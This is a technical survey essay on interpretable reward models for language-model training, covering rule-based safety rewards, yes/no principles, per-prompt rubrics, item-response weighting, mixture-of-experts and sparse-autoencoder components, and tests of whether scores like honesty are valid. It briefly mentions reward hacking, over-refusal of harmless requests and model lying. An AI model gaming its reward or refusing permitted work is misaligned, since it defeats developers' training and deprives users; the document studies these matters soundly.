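A loss of 0.6 points may not matter much in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Nine of these were reasonably accurate, and their base models and training prompts closely matched the policy's. They scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on RewardBench 2, but the resulting policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on nine tests. The least accurate of the nine reward models produced a slightly better policy than the most accurate. If developers can give up that much accuracy without harming the policy, they should be able to accept a loss of about half a point for scores that people can inspect. The argument is weaker for best-of-N sampling, where accuracy on the benchmark closely tracked the quality of the chosen answers.

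Supporters can also point out that a benchmark counts correct choices without showing what produced them. NVIDIA's best model trailed a Skywork model by 5.7 points on Chat Hard. On the tests in that category where humans had decided the right answer, the two models were within 2.2 points of each other, but Skywork's model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had decided it. NVIDIA's team suspects that Skywork's model had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data. Correct choices can also come from training data that overlaps with the test. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork removed 4,957 training pairs from a later release because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

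*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that when most of the winning responses in a dataset are detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry model may reward those qualities even on prompts where they are irrelevant. The model's accuracy can stay high as long as the test responses follow the same pattern.

The score itself is also hard to interpret. On RewardBench, the scores from NVIDIA's best model ran from −33.5 to about 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected. Regression models keep roughly to the raters' scale, so NVIDIA's team recommends them for filtering training data, where a developer may need a fixed cut-off. The team recommends Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning.

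The model trained only on helpfulness also has a readable scale, so developers can have one without splitting the score into separate objectives. If that model gives a response 1 out of 4, the developer knows the response is poor, but only a model with further scores can indicate whether the answer was wrong or merely hard to follow.

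## The case for criteria written for each prompt

Splitting helpfulness into qualities such as correctness and coherence only partly narrows down what is wrong with a poor response. A low correctness score could mean a false date, a misread question or half the request left undone. Some researchers conclude that criteria like "helpfulness" and "honesty" are too broad to score reliably. They would build the reward from statements narrow enough for a judge to mark true or false, such as "the response gives the year in which the Berlin Wall fell".

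Zhilin Wang's team at NVIDIA, which built HelpSteer's five scales, has since moved towards this view. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, argue that raters disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4, especially for narrow qualities. Few people could say where "concise" ends and "very concise" begins, but most can tell concise from not concise. Yes/no judgements do lose detail, because an answer that just misses a criterion gets the same "no" as one that ignores it. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe yes/no checklists as easy to add up but coarse.

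### OpenAI's rules for refusals

An early version of the idea added narrow rules to an ordinary reward model. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a problem with human safety ratings. When ranking responses to requests about self-harm, some raters favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries.

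The team instead wrote its policy as a set of propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language". A judge model estimates the probability that each is true of a response, and the reward becomes

total reward = reward model's score + Σᵢ wᵢ × P(proposition i is true)

They fitted the weights so that the total would rank sample responses as the policy required, which took a couple of minutes on a laptop. Researchers labelled only 518 responses, which they used to tune the judge's instructions. Human evaluators then compared three policies:

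| Safety training | Responses with no unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave a better balance than the human ratings, though not the safest policy. They also depended on a good judge model. The largest judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%, which is worse than chance.

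Mu and colleagues observed that language models answer specific questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. However, their rules applied to types of request rather than to individual prompts. One set covered every request the model should refuse outright, another covered those that called for a gentler refusal, and a third covered requests it should fulfil.

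### NVIDIA's yes/no principles

RLBFF, which stands for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, replaces a short set of rules with more than a thousand principles taken from people's written comments. NVIDIA published it in September 2025. The principles come from HelpSteer3-Feedback, a dataset of 40,821 prompts with two responses each, in which up to three people wrote a paragraph about each response. The team extracted them as follows:

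1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, reads each comment and lists the principles it touches on. For each principle it quotes the supporting passage and answers yes, no or partially. A complaint that some code lacks inline comments becomes "includes inline comments: no".
2. The team discards any principle whose quotation doesn't match the comment, because the model sometimes invents them.
3. They discard "helpfulness", which is an overall verdict, and every "partially", since nobody can say whether that means 10% or 90%. The "partially" answers made up 13.8% of the total.
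4. They keep a principle only if each of the other people who commented on the response mentioned something similar. A second model compares meanings, so that "correctness" can match "accuracy of information".

The last step reduced the 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. Merging matching versions from different people left 33,000, which contain 1,414 distinct principles. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority judgment agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time.

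The surviving principles are broader than you would expect from the argument for them. More than half are a single word, and the most common words are clarity, accuracy and relevance, which would fit easily into a fixed list of objectives. The fourth step probably explains this, because three people are more likely to mention the same general quality than the same small detail.

The reward model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, a response and a principle. Its reward is

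reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, the reward is 0. At 0.9 it is about 2.2 and at 0.99 about 4.6, so the reward reflects both which answer the model favours and how confident it is. To score a response for repetition, a user writes "avoidance of repetition" in the space for the principle, with no retraining. Each score takes less than a tenth of a second. A developer can score a response on several principles in turn to get a reward vector, without having chosen the principles before training, but must still decide how to combine the scores.

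A second version, built on the language model Qwen3-32B, writes out its reasoning before it answers and takes over ten seconds. The table compares both versions with a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data, with the same prompts and responses. PrincipleBench, the team's own test, contains 487 pairs of responses in which three raters agreed that only one response satisfied a given principle.

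| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Yes/no, with a principle chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Yes/no, with "accuracy of information" throughout | 81.9 | 70.9 | not reported |
| Yes/no, with written reasoning | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

The reasoning version's score of 81.4 was the highest on JudgeBench's leaderboard at the time. But the principles gave the yes/no models information that the Bradley–Terry model didn't have. On RM-Bench's safety questions, the team used "safety compliance" for requests that a model should refuse and "compliance with prompt instructions" for those it should answer, so the principle nearly revealed which kind of response was right. When the team used the same principle for every prompt, the faster version's lead over Bradley–Terry shrank from 5.1 to 3.4 points on RM-Bench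 and from 7.4 to 2.0 on JudgeBench.

For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, the team used the principle "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection with reasoning. It scored 74.5, while "accuracy of information" scored 69.4. A principle can evidently work for reasons its wording doesn't suggest, which is a drawback for a method meant to make rewards interpretable.

PrincipleBench is also a weak test of whether the model uses the principle it is given. The Bradley–Terry model, which is given no principle, came within 2.1 points of the best result, presumably because a response that fails on one principle is usually worse overall.

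Wang and colleagues then used the reasoning version to train a policy, also starting from Qwen3-32B. Each training prompt came with one principle, which only the reward model received. On Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, the policy's score rose from 44.0 to 55.6, while training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it only to 47.5. This is a large gain, but the Bradley–Terry model didn't write out its reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the yes/no principles contributed.

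### Rubrics as rewards

A principle such as "accuracy of facts" still applies to thousands of prompts, while a rubric can specify which facts a particular answer needs. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from the data company Scale AI, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) train policies on rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

Experts can write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, a test made of medical conversations. In that test, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion has a positive or negative point value and a mark for whether the response met it. Experts are expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write most of their rubrics from a reference answer. The reference answer matters. In one experiment on HealthBench questions, policies trained with different rewards scored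 as follows:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge rates the response from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge compares it with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

HealthBench grades with rubrics, which may favour policies trained on rubrics. The policies trained on science rubrics also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, so the benefit isn't confined to tests graded with rubrics.

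For each criterion, a judge model returns 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here *cⱼ* is the verdict on criterion *j* and *wⱼ* is its weight. The rubric's writer labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

One question in the dataset concerns a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of dose). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause harm. Four of the rubric's seven criteria are enough to show the calculation, applied here to three invented answers:

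| Criterion | Weight | A: gives all 780 mEq, with the formula | B: gives "150 mEq" and nothing else | C: gives 150 mEq, with reasons and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq (essential) | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial (important) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Warns about correcting too fast (pitfall) | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
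| **Reward** | 3.6 in total | **0.28** | **0.28** | **0.72** |

The last criterion penalises a missing warning only indirectly. A and B lose no points, but they don't get the 0.9 points, a quarter of the total, that C earns for its warning. The published rubric instead words the criterion as a fault worth −1 point. A negative weight also reduces the denominator in the formula, so a score can exceed full marks. With the published weights of 5, 5, 4 and −1, an answer that met the first three criteria and avoided the fault would score 14/13. In training, the team worded pitfalls as things to get right and gave them positive weights, as in the table.

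The columns are far more useful than a correctness score for anyone inspecting the reward. They show that A gets the dose wrong and that C leaves out the formula. They also show that the weights are faulty, because A and B tie even though only A recommends a dangerous dose.

### Separate verdicts or one reading of the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric at once, with the labels but no numerical weights, and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This gave the best results overall. They found fixed weighted sums easier to interpret and control but sometimes brittle, and left the choice between the two methods to developers.

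With separate verdicts, anyone can redo the sum and see which criterion lowered a response's score. Having the judge read the rubric as a whole is more accurate, but it loses much of what makes rubrics attractive. Readers can't tell how much the missing warning lowered the rating, although they can still see the criteria. A developer can't change a weight either, and can only reword the rubric and hope that the judge responds as intended.

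Weights may matter less than the formula suggests. In another test on HealthBench, policies scored 37.2% with complete rubrics, 37.2% without the pitfalls and 38.8% without the importance labels. The pitfalls may have had no effect because the models that wrote them didn't know which mistakes the policy tended to make.

### Replacing hand-set points

The tie between A and B is an example of a general problem with points. They express how much a criterion should count, but different sets of verdicts can add up to the same total. In September 2026, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, proposed a method called Rubric Response Theory, which borrows from the statistics of school examinations. It treats each verdict as evidence about a hidden quality *z* of the response:

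P(response meets criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ × (z − bⱼ))

Φ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at zero. The criterion's difficulty, *bⱼ*, is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting it. Its discrimination, *aⱼ*, sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network estimates both from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and is trained further on new verdicts as the policy improves. The reward is the value of *z* that best fits all the verdicts on a response, given the prior assumption that most responses are near average.

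Suppose that only the first two medical criteria count, that both have a discrimination of 1, and that the formula has a difficulty of 0 and the right dose a difficulty of 2. If qualities vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most likely quality is 0.43 for A and 0.62 for B. B now wins the tie because few responses get the dose right. The calculation doesn't include the danger of a wrong dose, and if the difficulties were swapped, A would win. The method measures how much a verdict reveals about quality, not how much the criterion matters to a patient.

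Yazdani and colleagues trained some policies with this reward and others with ordinary points, on four datasets. With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, the new reward raised the average share of criteria met from 73.4% to 75.1%. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points, and each result comes from one training run, so the evidence that the new reward produces better policies is slight. Responses were shorter with the new reward in all twelve combinations of policy and dataset.

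The time saving is clearer. Once the method has estimated the criteria, it can use only the most informative ones. Judging half of the criteria instead of all of them cut the time for each training step by about a quarter. The resulting policy came within 0.1 points of one trained on ordinary points with every criterion judged.

The method assumes that all the criteria in a rubric reflect one shared quality, so a better response is more likely to meet each of them. That seems reasonable for four criteria about one dose, but it fits less well when a rubric asks for both brevity and full detail. The team suggests that rubrics with such trade-offs may need several hidden qualities. The method also has no weight that a developer can raise when safety should count for more.

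### Compared with fixed objectives

Rubrics written for each prompt explain individual scores better than fixed objectives do. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a generic list, with criteria such as "response is concise", on every prompt, and it did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to requirements and mistakes that a general list misses. The generic list was a weak baseline, though, because its criteria all had equal weights, whereas ArmoRM's weights vary with the prompt.

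Fixed objectives are easier to adjust for all prompts at once. A developer using NVIDIA's weighted sum can change the weight of correctness for every prompt by editing one number. To change the weight of honesty in the medical rubrics, the developer would first have to find every criterion that concerns it among about 155,000, because none of the four labels means "honesty". Dividing by the total weight only puts rewards on the same range, although Gunjal and colleagues say it makes them comparable across prompts. The right dose counts for 28% of the reward in the four-criterion example and 19% in the full rubric of seven. A response can also make up for a serious failure by meeting enough lesser criteria, which matters for reward hacking.

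Supporters can reply that training often compares a response only with others to the same prompt. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in the NVIDIA, Scale AI and Rubric Response Theory experiments, subtracts the average reward for the prompt, so responses gain no advantage from a rubric that gives high scores to all of them. That answers the worry that rubrics score on different scales, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to change one priority across all prompts.

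*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines criteria written for each task with fixed objectives, for agents, which are language models that act through software tools. GPT-5.1 writes yes/no criteria for each task, and every criterion belongs to one of four objectives: safe choice of tools, safe inputs to those tools, safe responses and helpfulness. Each objective has a set weight for each type of task, so a developer can change its weight for all harmless tasks at once. The developer can also still see which criterion failed. Ordinary code checks nearly all the criteria, for example by looking for a required tool call, and a judge model decides only whether the agent refused. Training Qwen3-8B this way cut its average risk score from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its accuracy at calling tools fell from 83.7% to 79.5%.

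Most rubrics are harder to score without a judge, and separate verdicts take a lot of computation. With 16 responses per prompt and 7.5 criteria, a developer needs about 120 verdicts for one prompt, whereas ArmoRM produces all nineteen scores in a single pass. Yazdani and colleagues found that judging took longer than any other stage of training. They also found that between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group. Those criteria can't affect the ranking under a weighted sum, whatever their weights.

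The most direct challenge to writing criteria for each prompt is *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that rubrics can make a judge less accurate. When the language model Qwen3-8B chose the best response on RewardBench 2 without a rubric, it was right 57.0% of the time. When it first wrote a rubric for each prompt, its accuracy fell to 50.6%. With rubrics, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained 0.4 points on that benchmark but lost 1.7 on the original RewardBench. In a sample of Qwen3-8B's errors, 34.2% involved a missing criterion and 24.1% involved one that was too rigid or irrelevant. The model writes each rubric from the prompt alone, so it can't predict what will distinguish the responses.

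This conflicts with the gains at Scale AI less than it seems to, because the best model-written rubrics there came from reference answers, and Yue and colleagues exempt the human-written rubrics of benchmarks from their criticism. Their alternative is a single set of instructions for a whole domain, such as mathematics or safety. A model develops the instructions from 100 examples, and the judge then uses them for every prompt in that domain, without a separate rubric for each. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 to 70.5%.

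## The case for components learned first and named afterwards

Anyone who writes a list of objectives or a rubric has to guess in advance which differences between responses will matter. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values. Responses that stress sustainability win about 34 percentage points less often than others, after controlling for length. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. Hostility to green causes is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the raters put themselves in the political centre or on the left. It's hard to imagine anyone putting this preference on a list of objectives beforehand.

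Some researchers conclude that developers shouldn't decide in advance which components make up preferences. They let a model learn several components from preference pairs alone and then find out what each one does. This avoids having to rate every response on every objective. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that a named score is also opaque, because a helpfulness score of 3 doesn't show which features of the text produced it.

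### Experts without names

Yifan Wang and colleagues, who are mostly at Saarland University, built a sparse mixture-of-experts reward model. It has the same outline as ArmoRM, with a frozen backbone (here a reward model with 3 billion parameters), linear scoring layers and a gating network, but nobody tells the scoring layers, or experts, what to measure:

overall score = Σₖ πₖ(prompt) × rₖ(prompt, response)

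Here *rₖ* is the score from expert *k* and *πₖ* is its weight.

In training, each expert makes its own prediction about each preference pair. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the expert's two scores into a probability *Pₖ* that raters preferred the chosen response, and the penalty is

preference penalty = −log Σₖ πₖ × Pₖ

Suppose two experts have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 to the chosen response. The weighted sum is 0.78, and the penalty is about 0.25. Because each expert's probability enters the sum separately, training can correct one expert without pushing the others in the same direction.

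That freedom alone didn't produce distinct experts. In the ordinary version, the gating network gave all the experts almost equal weight on every prompt, and their judgments were similar. Wang and colleagues therefore added three terms:

total penalty = preference penalty + 0.5 × S − 0.5 × B + 2 × D

- *S* measures how widely the gating network spreads the weights for a single prompt. It is the entropy of the weights, −Σ πₖ log πₖ, divided by its maximum, so it is 0 when one expert gets everything and 1 when all get equal shares. Lowering *S* leaves few experts for each prompt.
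- *B* is the same measure applied to the average weights over a batch of prompts. Raising it keeps all the experts in use. Without it, the model could lower *S* by sending every prompt to the same expert.
- *D* is the average squared correlation between two experts' score differences on the same preference pairs. Lowering it makes their judgments unrelated, so that they often disagree.

For a question about why an atomic shell can hold at most 18 electrons, one of five experts gets 96.7% of the weight, which makes *S* about 0.10. For a question about whether to crush garlic ten minutes before cooking, a cooking expert gets 87.7%. The other 12.3% goes to the main expert from the electron question, perhaps because the garlic question mentions a chemical reaction.

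### The Reddit test

To test whether the experts correspond to anything recognisable, the team used data with a known structure. They took questions from 16 Reddit forums, each with a preferred and a less preferred reply, and grouped the forums into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. They then trained models with five experts on 36,000 pairs without category labels.

After training, they labelled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts where it had the most weight. Purity is the share of an expert's top 50 test prompts that belong to the same category. Specialisation compares an expert's accuracy on its own category with the average accuracy of all the experts on that category.

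| Measure | Ordinary experts | Sparse experts |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Share of the four categories with an expert | 67% | 100% |
| Specialisation, in percentage points | −0.4 | 5.6 |
| Accuracy on preference pairs | 72.9% | 70.2% |

The three terms changed what the experts learned but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. A reward model with one score was right 70.7% of the time, so the sparse version lost all the accuracy gained by having several experts.

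Academic questions make up 41% of the test set, so an expert labelled academic would reach about 41% purity on prompts drawn at random. Purity also varies between runs. The table shows averages over three runs, but in a separate single run with all three terms switched off, purity was 74.4%. Another setting reached 92.0% while sending nearly every prompt to one expert. This is possible because purity counts an expert's top 50 prompts however little weight it has on them. High purity is therefore informative only if the model also uses all its experts.

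Most of the lost accuracy was in the academic and professional categories. In one run, the expert labelled "fiction" was right on 69.5% of academic questions, while the two academic experts were right on 65.8% and 67.6%. Wang and colleagues blame the gating network for failing to choose the best expert, and think the experts themselves could do better. That explanation fits the numbers, but it also means the labels can mislead. "Fiction" describes the prompts on which that expert has the most weight, which are not necessarily the ones it judges best.

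### Twenty experts and their descriptions

The team also ran a larger test on real preference data, which doesn't come sorted into four clear categories. They trained 20 experts on 36,000 pairs from the preference-700K mixture and doubled the weight on balance. To name each expert, they gave a language model the 20 prompts on which that expert had the most weight and asked what the prompts had in common. The model named one expert "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". Others received requests for summaries, computer code, legal advice or help with something harmful.

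A second language model tested each description by deciding whether each of 200 new prompts matched it. Fidelity is the correlation between these yes/no answers and the expert's weights. A description with high fidelity predicts for which prompts the gating network will use the expert.

| Reward model | Description fidelity | Specialisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | – | – | 83.5% |
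| Ordinary experts | 0.29 | 0.1 | 84.8% |
| Sparse experts | 0.38 | 15.1 | 83.8% |

Because there are no preset categories, specialisation here means an expert's lead over the average expert on the tenth of prompts where it has the most weight. A lead of 15 points is large, and accuracy fell by only one point. The descriptions are less impressive, since a fidelity of 0.38 is a modest correlation and individual experts ranged from 0.62 to −0.19. The expert with the lowest score was described as handling software and IT advice, but it tended to get less weight on prompts that matched that description.

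There are also fewer than twenty distinct components, because some overlap. Three experts concern harmful requests, and the weights of two of these correlate at 0.96. Another two concern questions with false or absurd premises.

Five people with training in computing or linguistics then looked at five experts from each model. They rated how well each expert's top ten prompts belonged together and how well the language model's description fitted them. The sparse experts scored highest on both, but only the improvement in how well the prompts belonged together was statistically significant.

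The accuracy result depends on the data. On votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), sparse experts were 60.2% accurate and ordinary experts 61.1%, while a single score was 64.6% accurate. The sparse experts' fidelity was only 0.23.

### From prompts received to responses rewarded

If a cooking expert prefers one answer about garlic to another, its name doesn't explain why. The better answer might be more accurate, shorter or funnier. In August 2026, most of the same team addressed this in *Beyond Routing Weights*, where Wang and colleagues point out that a weight shows which prompts an expert receives but not how it judges the responses. Their method, Contribution-Contrast, names an expert from the preference pairs on which it makes the most difference:

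contribution contrast = weight × |score of chosen response − score of rejected response|

Invented numbers for one expert show why the multiplication matters:

| Preference pair | Weight | Score difference | Contribution contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar soup recipes | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A precise baking tip and a vague one | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| A legal answer and a joke | 0.02 | 5.0 | 0.10 |

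Ranking by weight puts the soup first, although the expert gives the two recipes nearly the same score. Ranking by score difference puts the legal question first, although the expert has almost no weight there. Contribution-Contrast puts the baking tip first. A language model then reads the top ten pairs, each marked with the response that gained more from the expert, and describes the pattern. The team also changed the three training terms to act on contributions instead of weights.

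The resulting names describe responses much more often. On preference-700K, one expert favours correcting a false premise over accepting it, and another favours long conversational answers over concise ones. These preferences are close to honesty and verbosity, though neither was specified as an objective beforehand. On Reddit, one expert rewards blunt, sardonic humour, and another rewards legal answers that cite statutes.

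| Measure | Weights, 700K | Contribution-Contrast, 700K | Weights, Reddit | Contribution-Contrast, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description fidelity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Expert agrees with whole model | 87.9% | 97.4% | 61.6% | 92.9% |
| Removing expert changes the verdict | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Lead over other experts, in points | 17.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| Reward model accuracy | 84.4% | 83.6% | 70.4% | 68.6% |

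Fidelity in this table isn't comparable with the earlier 0.38, because the judge now reads two responses and decides which fits the description better. The next three rows use the pairs that rank highest for each expert. Human raters also preferred Contribution-Contrast, for the coherence of its examples and for its descriptions.

The third row shows a limit on what these descriptions can explain. Even on the pairs where an expert contributes most, removing it from the 700K model changes which response wins only about once in 77 cases. The remaining experts usually score the same response higher, so a description can be true of an expert without being the reason a response won. High agreement with the whole model is also easy to get. When the team switched off all three terms on the Reddit data, the experts became nearly identical and agreed with the whole model 99.8% of the time.

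### The route through sparse autoencoders

A competing approach is to look for much smaller components. Zhang and colleagues' model, SARM, has a sparse autoencoder built into the reward model itself, whereas *SAFER* uses one to examine finished reward models. In the larger version of SARM, an encoder expands the hidden state from 4,096 numbers to a list of about 65,000 and sets all but the largest 192 to zero. A decoder tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list, and training reduces the squared error. Each position in the list is a feature, and the number there is its activation. Because so few features can be active at once, a feature is most useful if it stands for something that recurs in many texts.

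The team trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of web text, then fixed the encoder in place halfway up a language model and discarded the layers above it. They trained the rest on 80,000 preference pairs. The reward is a weighted sum:

overall score = Σᵢ wᵢ × activation of feature i

Only active features contribute to a score, so anyone can list the features behind it. Each weight *wᵢ* is the same for every prompt, unlike the weights in a mixture of experts.

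The team named each feature by showing GPT-4o passages that activate it. One feature, named for harmful actions and advice, activates on text about stealing card details and deleting evidence, and has a negative weight. Another, named for ethical considerations, has a positive weight. Its examples include a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a stock closing line that invites further questions. If polite closing lines activate this feature, a response may earn a higher reward without any ethical content. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training the autoencoder this way doesn't guarantee features that match the concepts people want.

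SARM's accuracy is disputed. Its largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of 71.8 for Skywork-Reward v0.2, though the comparison omitted Skywork-Reward-V2. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features do help. But when a rival team, Yifan Wang and colleagues, trained SARM on their preference-700K sample, it reached only 75.7%, with a fidelity of 0.09. They suspect that features learned from general web text fit preference data poorly. *SparseRM* (2025) reports that feeding the activations straight into the layer that computes the reward also limited performance, because too few of them are non-zero to carry everything relevant to a preference.

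WIMHF, the method in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, takes its features from the preference data itself. It works in three steps:

1. A standard text-embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers. WIMHF subtracts one response's list from the other's and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
2. A language model reads five pairs with high activation and describes how the two responses differ. A second model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and WIMHF drops any feature whose description doesn't predict its activations.
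3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the chance of winning:

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × activation + γ × difference in length)))

The coefficient *β* shows whether raters like the feature. Including length separately prevents a feature from getting credit just because it tends to appear in longer answers.

Across seven datasets, Movva and colleagues found that these few features achieved an average of 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. They also checked the features against some raters' written explanations, which WIMHF did not use. At least one of the four active features matched the explanation in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. This is better evidence for the names than is available for most methods, because it comes from the people who made the choices.

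WIMHF has little chance of finding truthfulness, however, because it relies on text embeddings, which are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. This is partly why the team removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding.

### Topics instead of qualities

The main objection to learning components first and naming them afterwards is that they are mostly not what developers want to inspect or adjust. The twenty experts named from their weights cover topics and tasks, such as mathematics, summaries and legal advice, and none covers honesty. This is almost inevitable because the gating network reads only the prompt and gives most of the weight to one or two experts. The cooking expert therefore has to score every aspect of a cooking answer, including honesty, safety and length. It is in effect a small single-score reward model for cooking, and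 just as opaque. An honesty expert would need to contribute on every topic alongside other experts, which the first added term discourages.

The properties that sparse autoencoders find in responses are often superficial. *DSPA* (2026), which uses autoencoder features to steer a language model, found that the features related to preferences were mostly markers of style and conversation, such as tone, hedging and requests for clarification. Only one concerned safety directly. The method averages over many prompts, which favours features common to all of them, so rarer qualities may be present but hard to see.

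Yifan Wang's team accepts that weights reveal an expert's domain but not how it evaluates a response. They argue that domains are still useful for personalisation, since users care about different things in different contexts. They also report that their experts adapt to new preferences from 50 examples much better than ordinary ones do. For the qualities that weights don't reveal, they point to work like Contribution-Contrast. Its names are an improvement, but three of its twenty experts on preference-700K have the identical description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints", and the paper warns that the method can't guarantee that experts correspond to meaningful preferences. The team's reply is persuasive for a developer who wants to adapt a reward to different users, but much less so for one who needs to raise the weight of honesty.

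The names are a separate weakness, because a language model writes them from a handful of examples and another language model usually checks them. Movva and colleagues treat their descriptions as a starting point and advise developers to read the examples behind them. Even a rough name can be useful this way. WIMHF's strongest finding in LMArena's data was that refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The examples showed voters choosing harmful answers over proper refusals. The team reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere.

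## Whether the scores measure what their names say

ArmoRM's nineteen scores took their names from the ratings in its source datasets, before anyone had seen how the scores behaved. Other researchers now rely on those names. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a small Llama model on preferences built from pairs of ArmoRM's scores, such as honesty, verbosity and safety, and then graded it on five of ArmoRM's scores. If the honesty score measures something other than honesty, an experiment like this can't reveal the mistake, because it uses ArmoRM's scores for both training and grading.

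### What would show that a name is right

A score labelled "honesty" should agree with other measures of honesty. It should also differ from the scores for other qualities, since a score that always moves with helpfulness is just a second helpfulness score. Psychologists call these two properties convergent and discriminant validity. The score should also change when only the honesty of a response changes. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) tests rubrics for discriminant validity by mixing in impostor criteria, such as generic statements about quality, and checking whether a panel of expert personas rates the real criteria as more relevant.

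Testing the third property requires response pairs that differ on one objective and match on the rest. Suppose one response acknowledges a gap in the model's knowledge and is also a hundred words shorter than the other. If it gets the higher honesty score, either difference could be the reason.

It is hard to match responses on surface features such as length. RewardBench limits the length of the better responses so that a preference for long answers won't help. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that this reversed the problem, because always picking the shorter response is right on 59.7% of pairs. Across five public datasets, simple predictors given only surface features reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels.

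The same team ran the kind of test that named scores need, though on seven judge models instead of reward models. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The team made small edits to the claims, and human annotators established which edits changed the right verdict. Each judge then got two numbers:

S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stayed the same

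R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changed

Both S and R are necessary, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S and an R of zero. The judges scored 0.945 on S but only 0.319 on R, so they missed about two-thirds of the meaningful edits. They were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader (from "this basin" to "all basins") than when it made a claim sound more certain (from "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves"). This is a problem for honesty ratings, which depend on how certain a response sounds. ArmoRM learned honesty from the ratings of a judge model, GPT-4, although these results don't show how well GPT-4 rated honesty.

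### Honesty

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a model as lying when its statement differs from its belief. Two models could write the same sentence about the same event when only one of them believes it. A reward model that reads only the prompt and the response has to give both the same score, so no amount of training data would let it measure honesty in this sense. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for evaluating rubrics, checks whether a judge can assess each criterion from the prompt, the response and any supplied context, and honesty as MASK defines it would fail that check.

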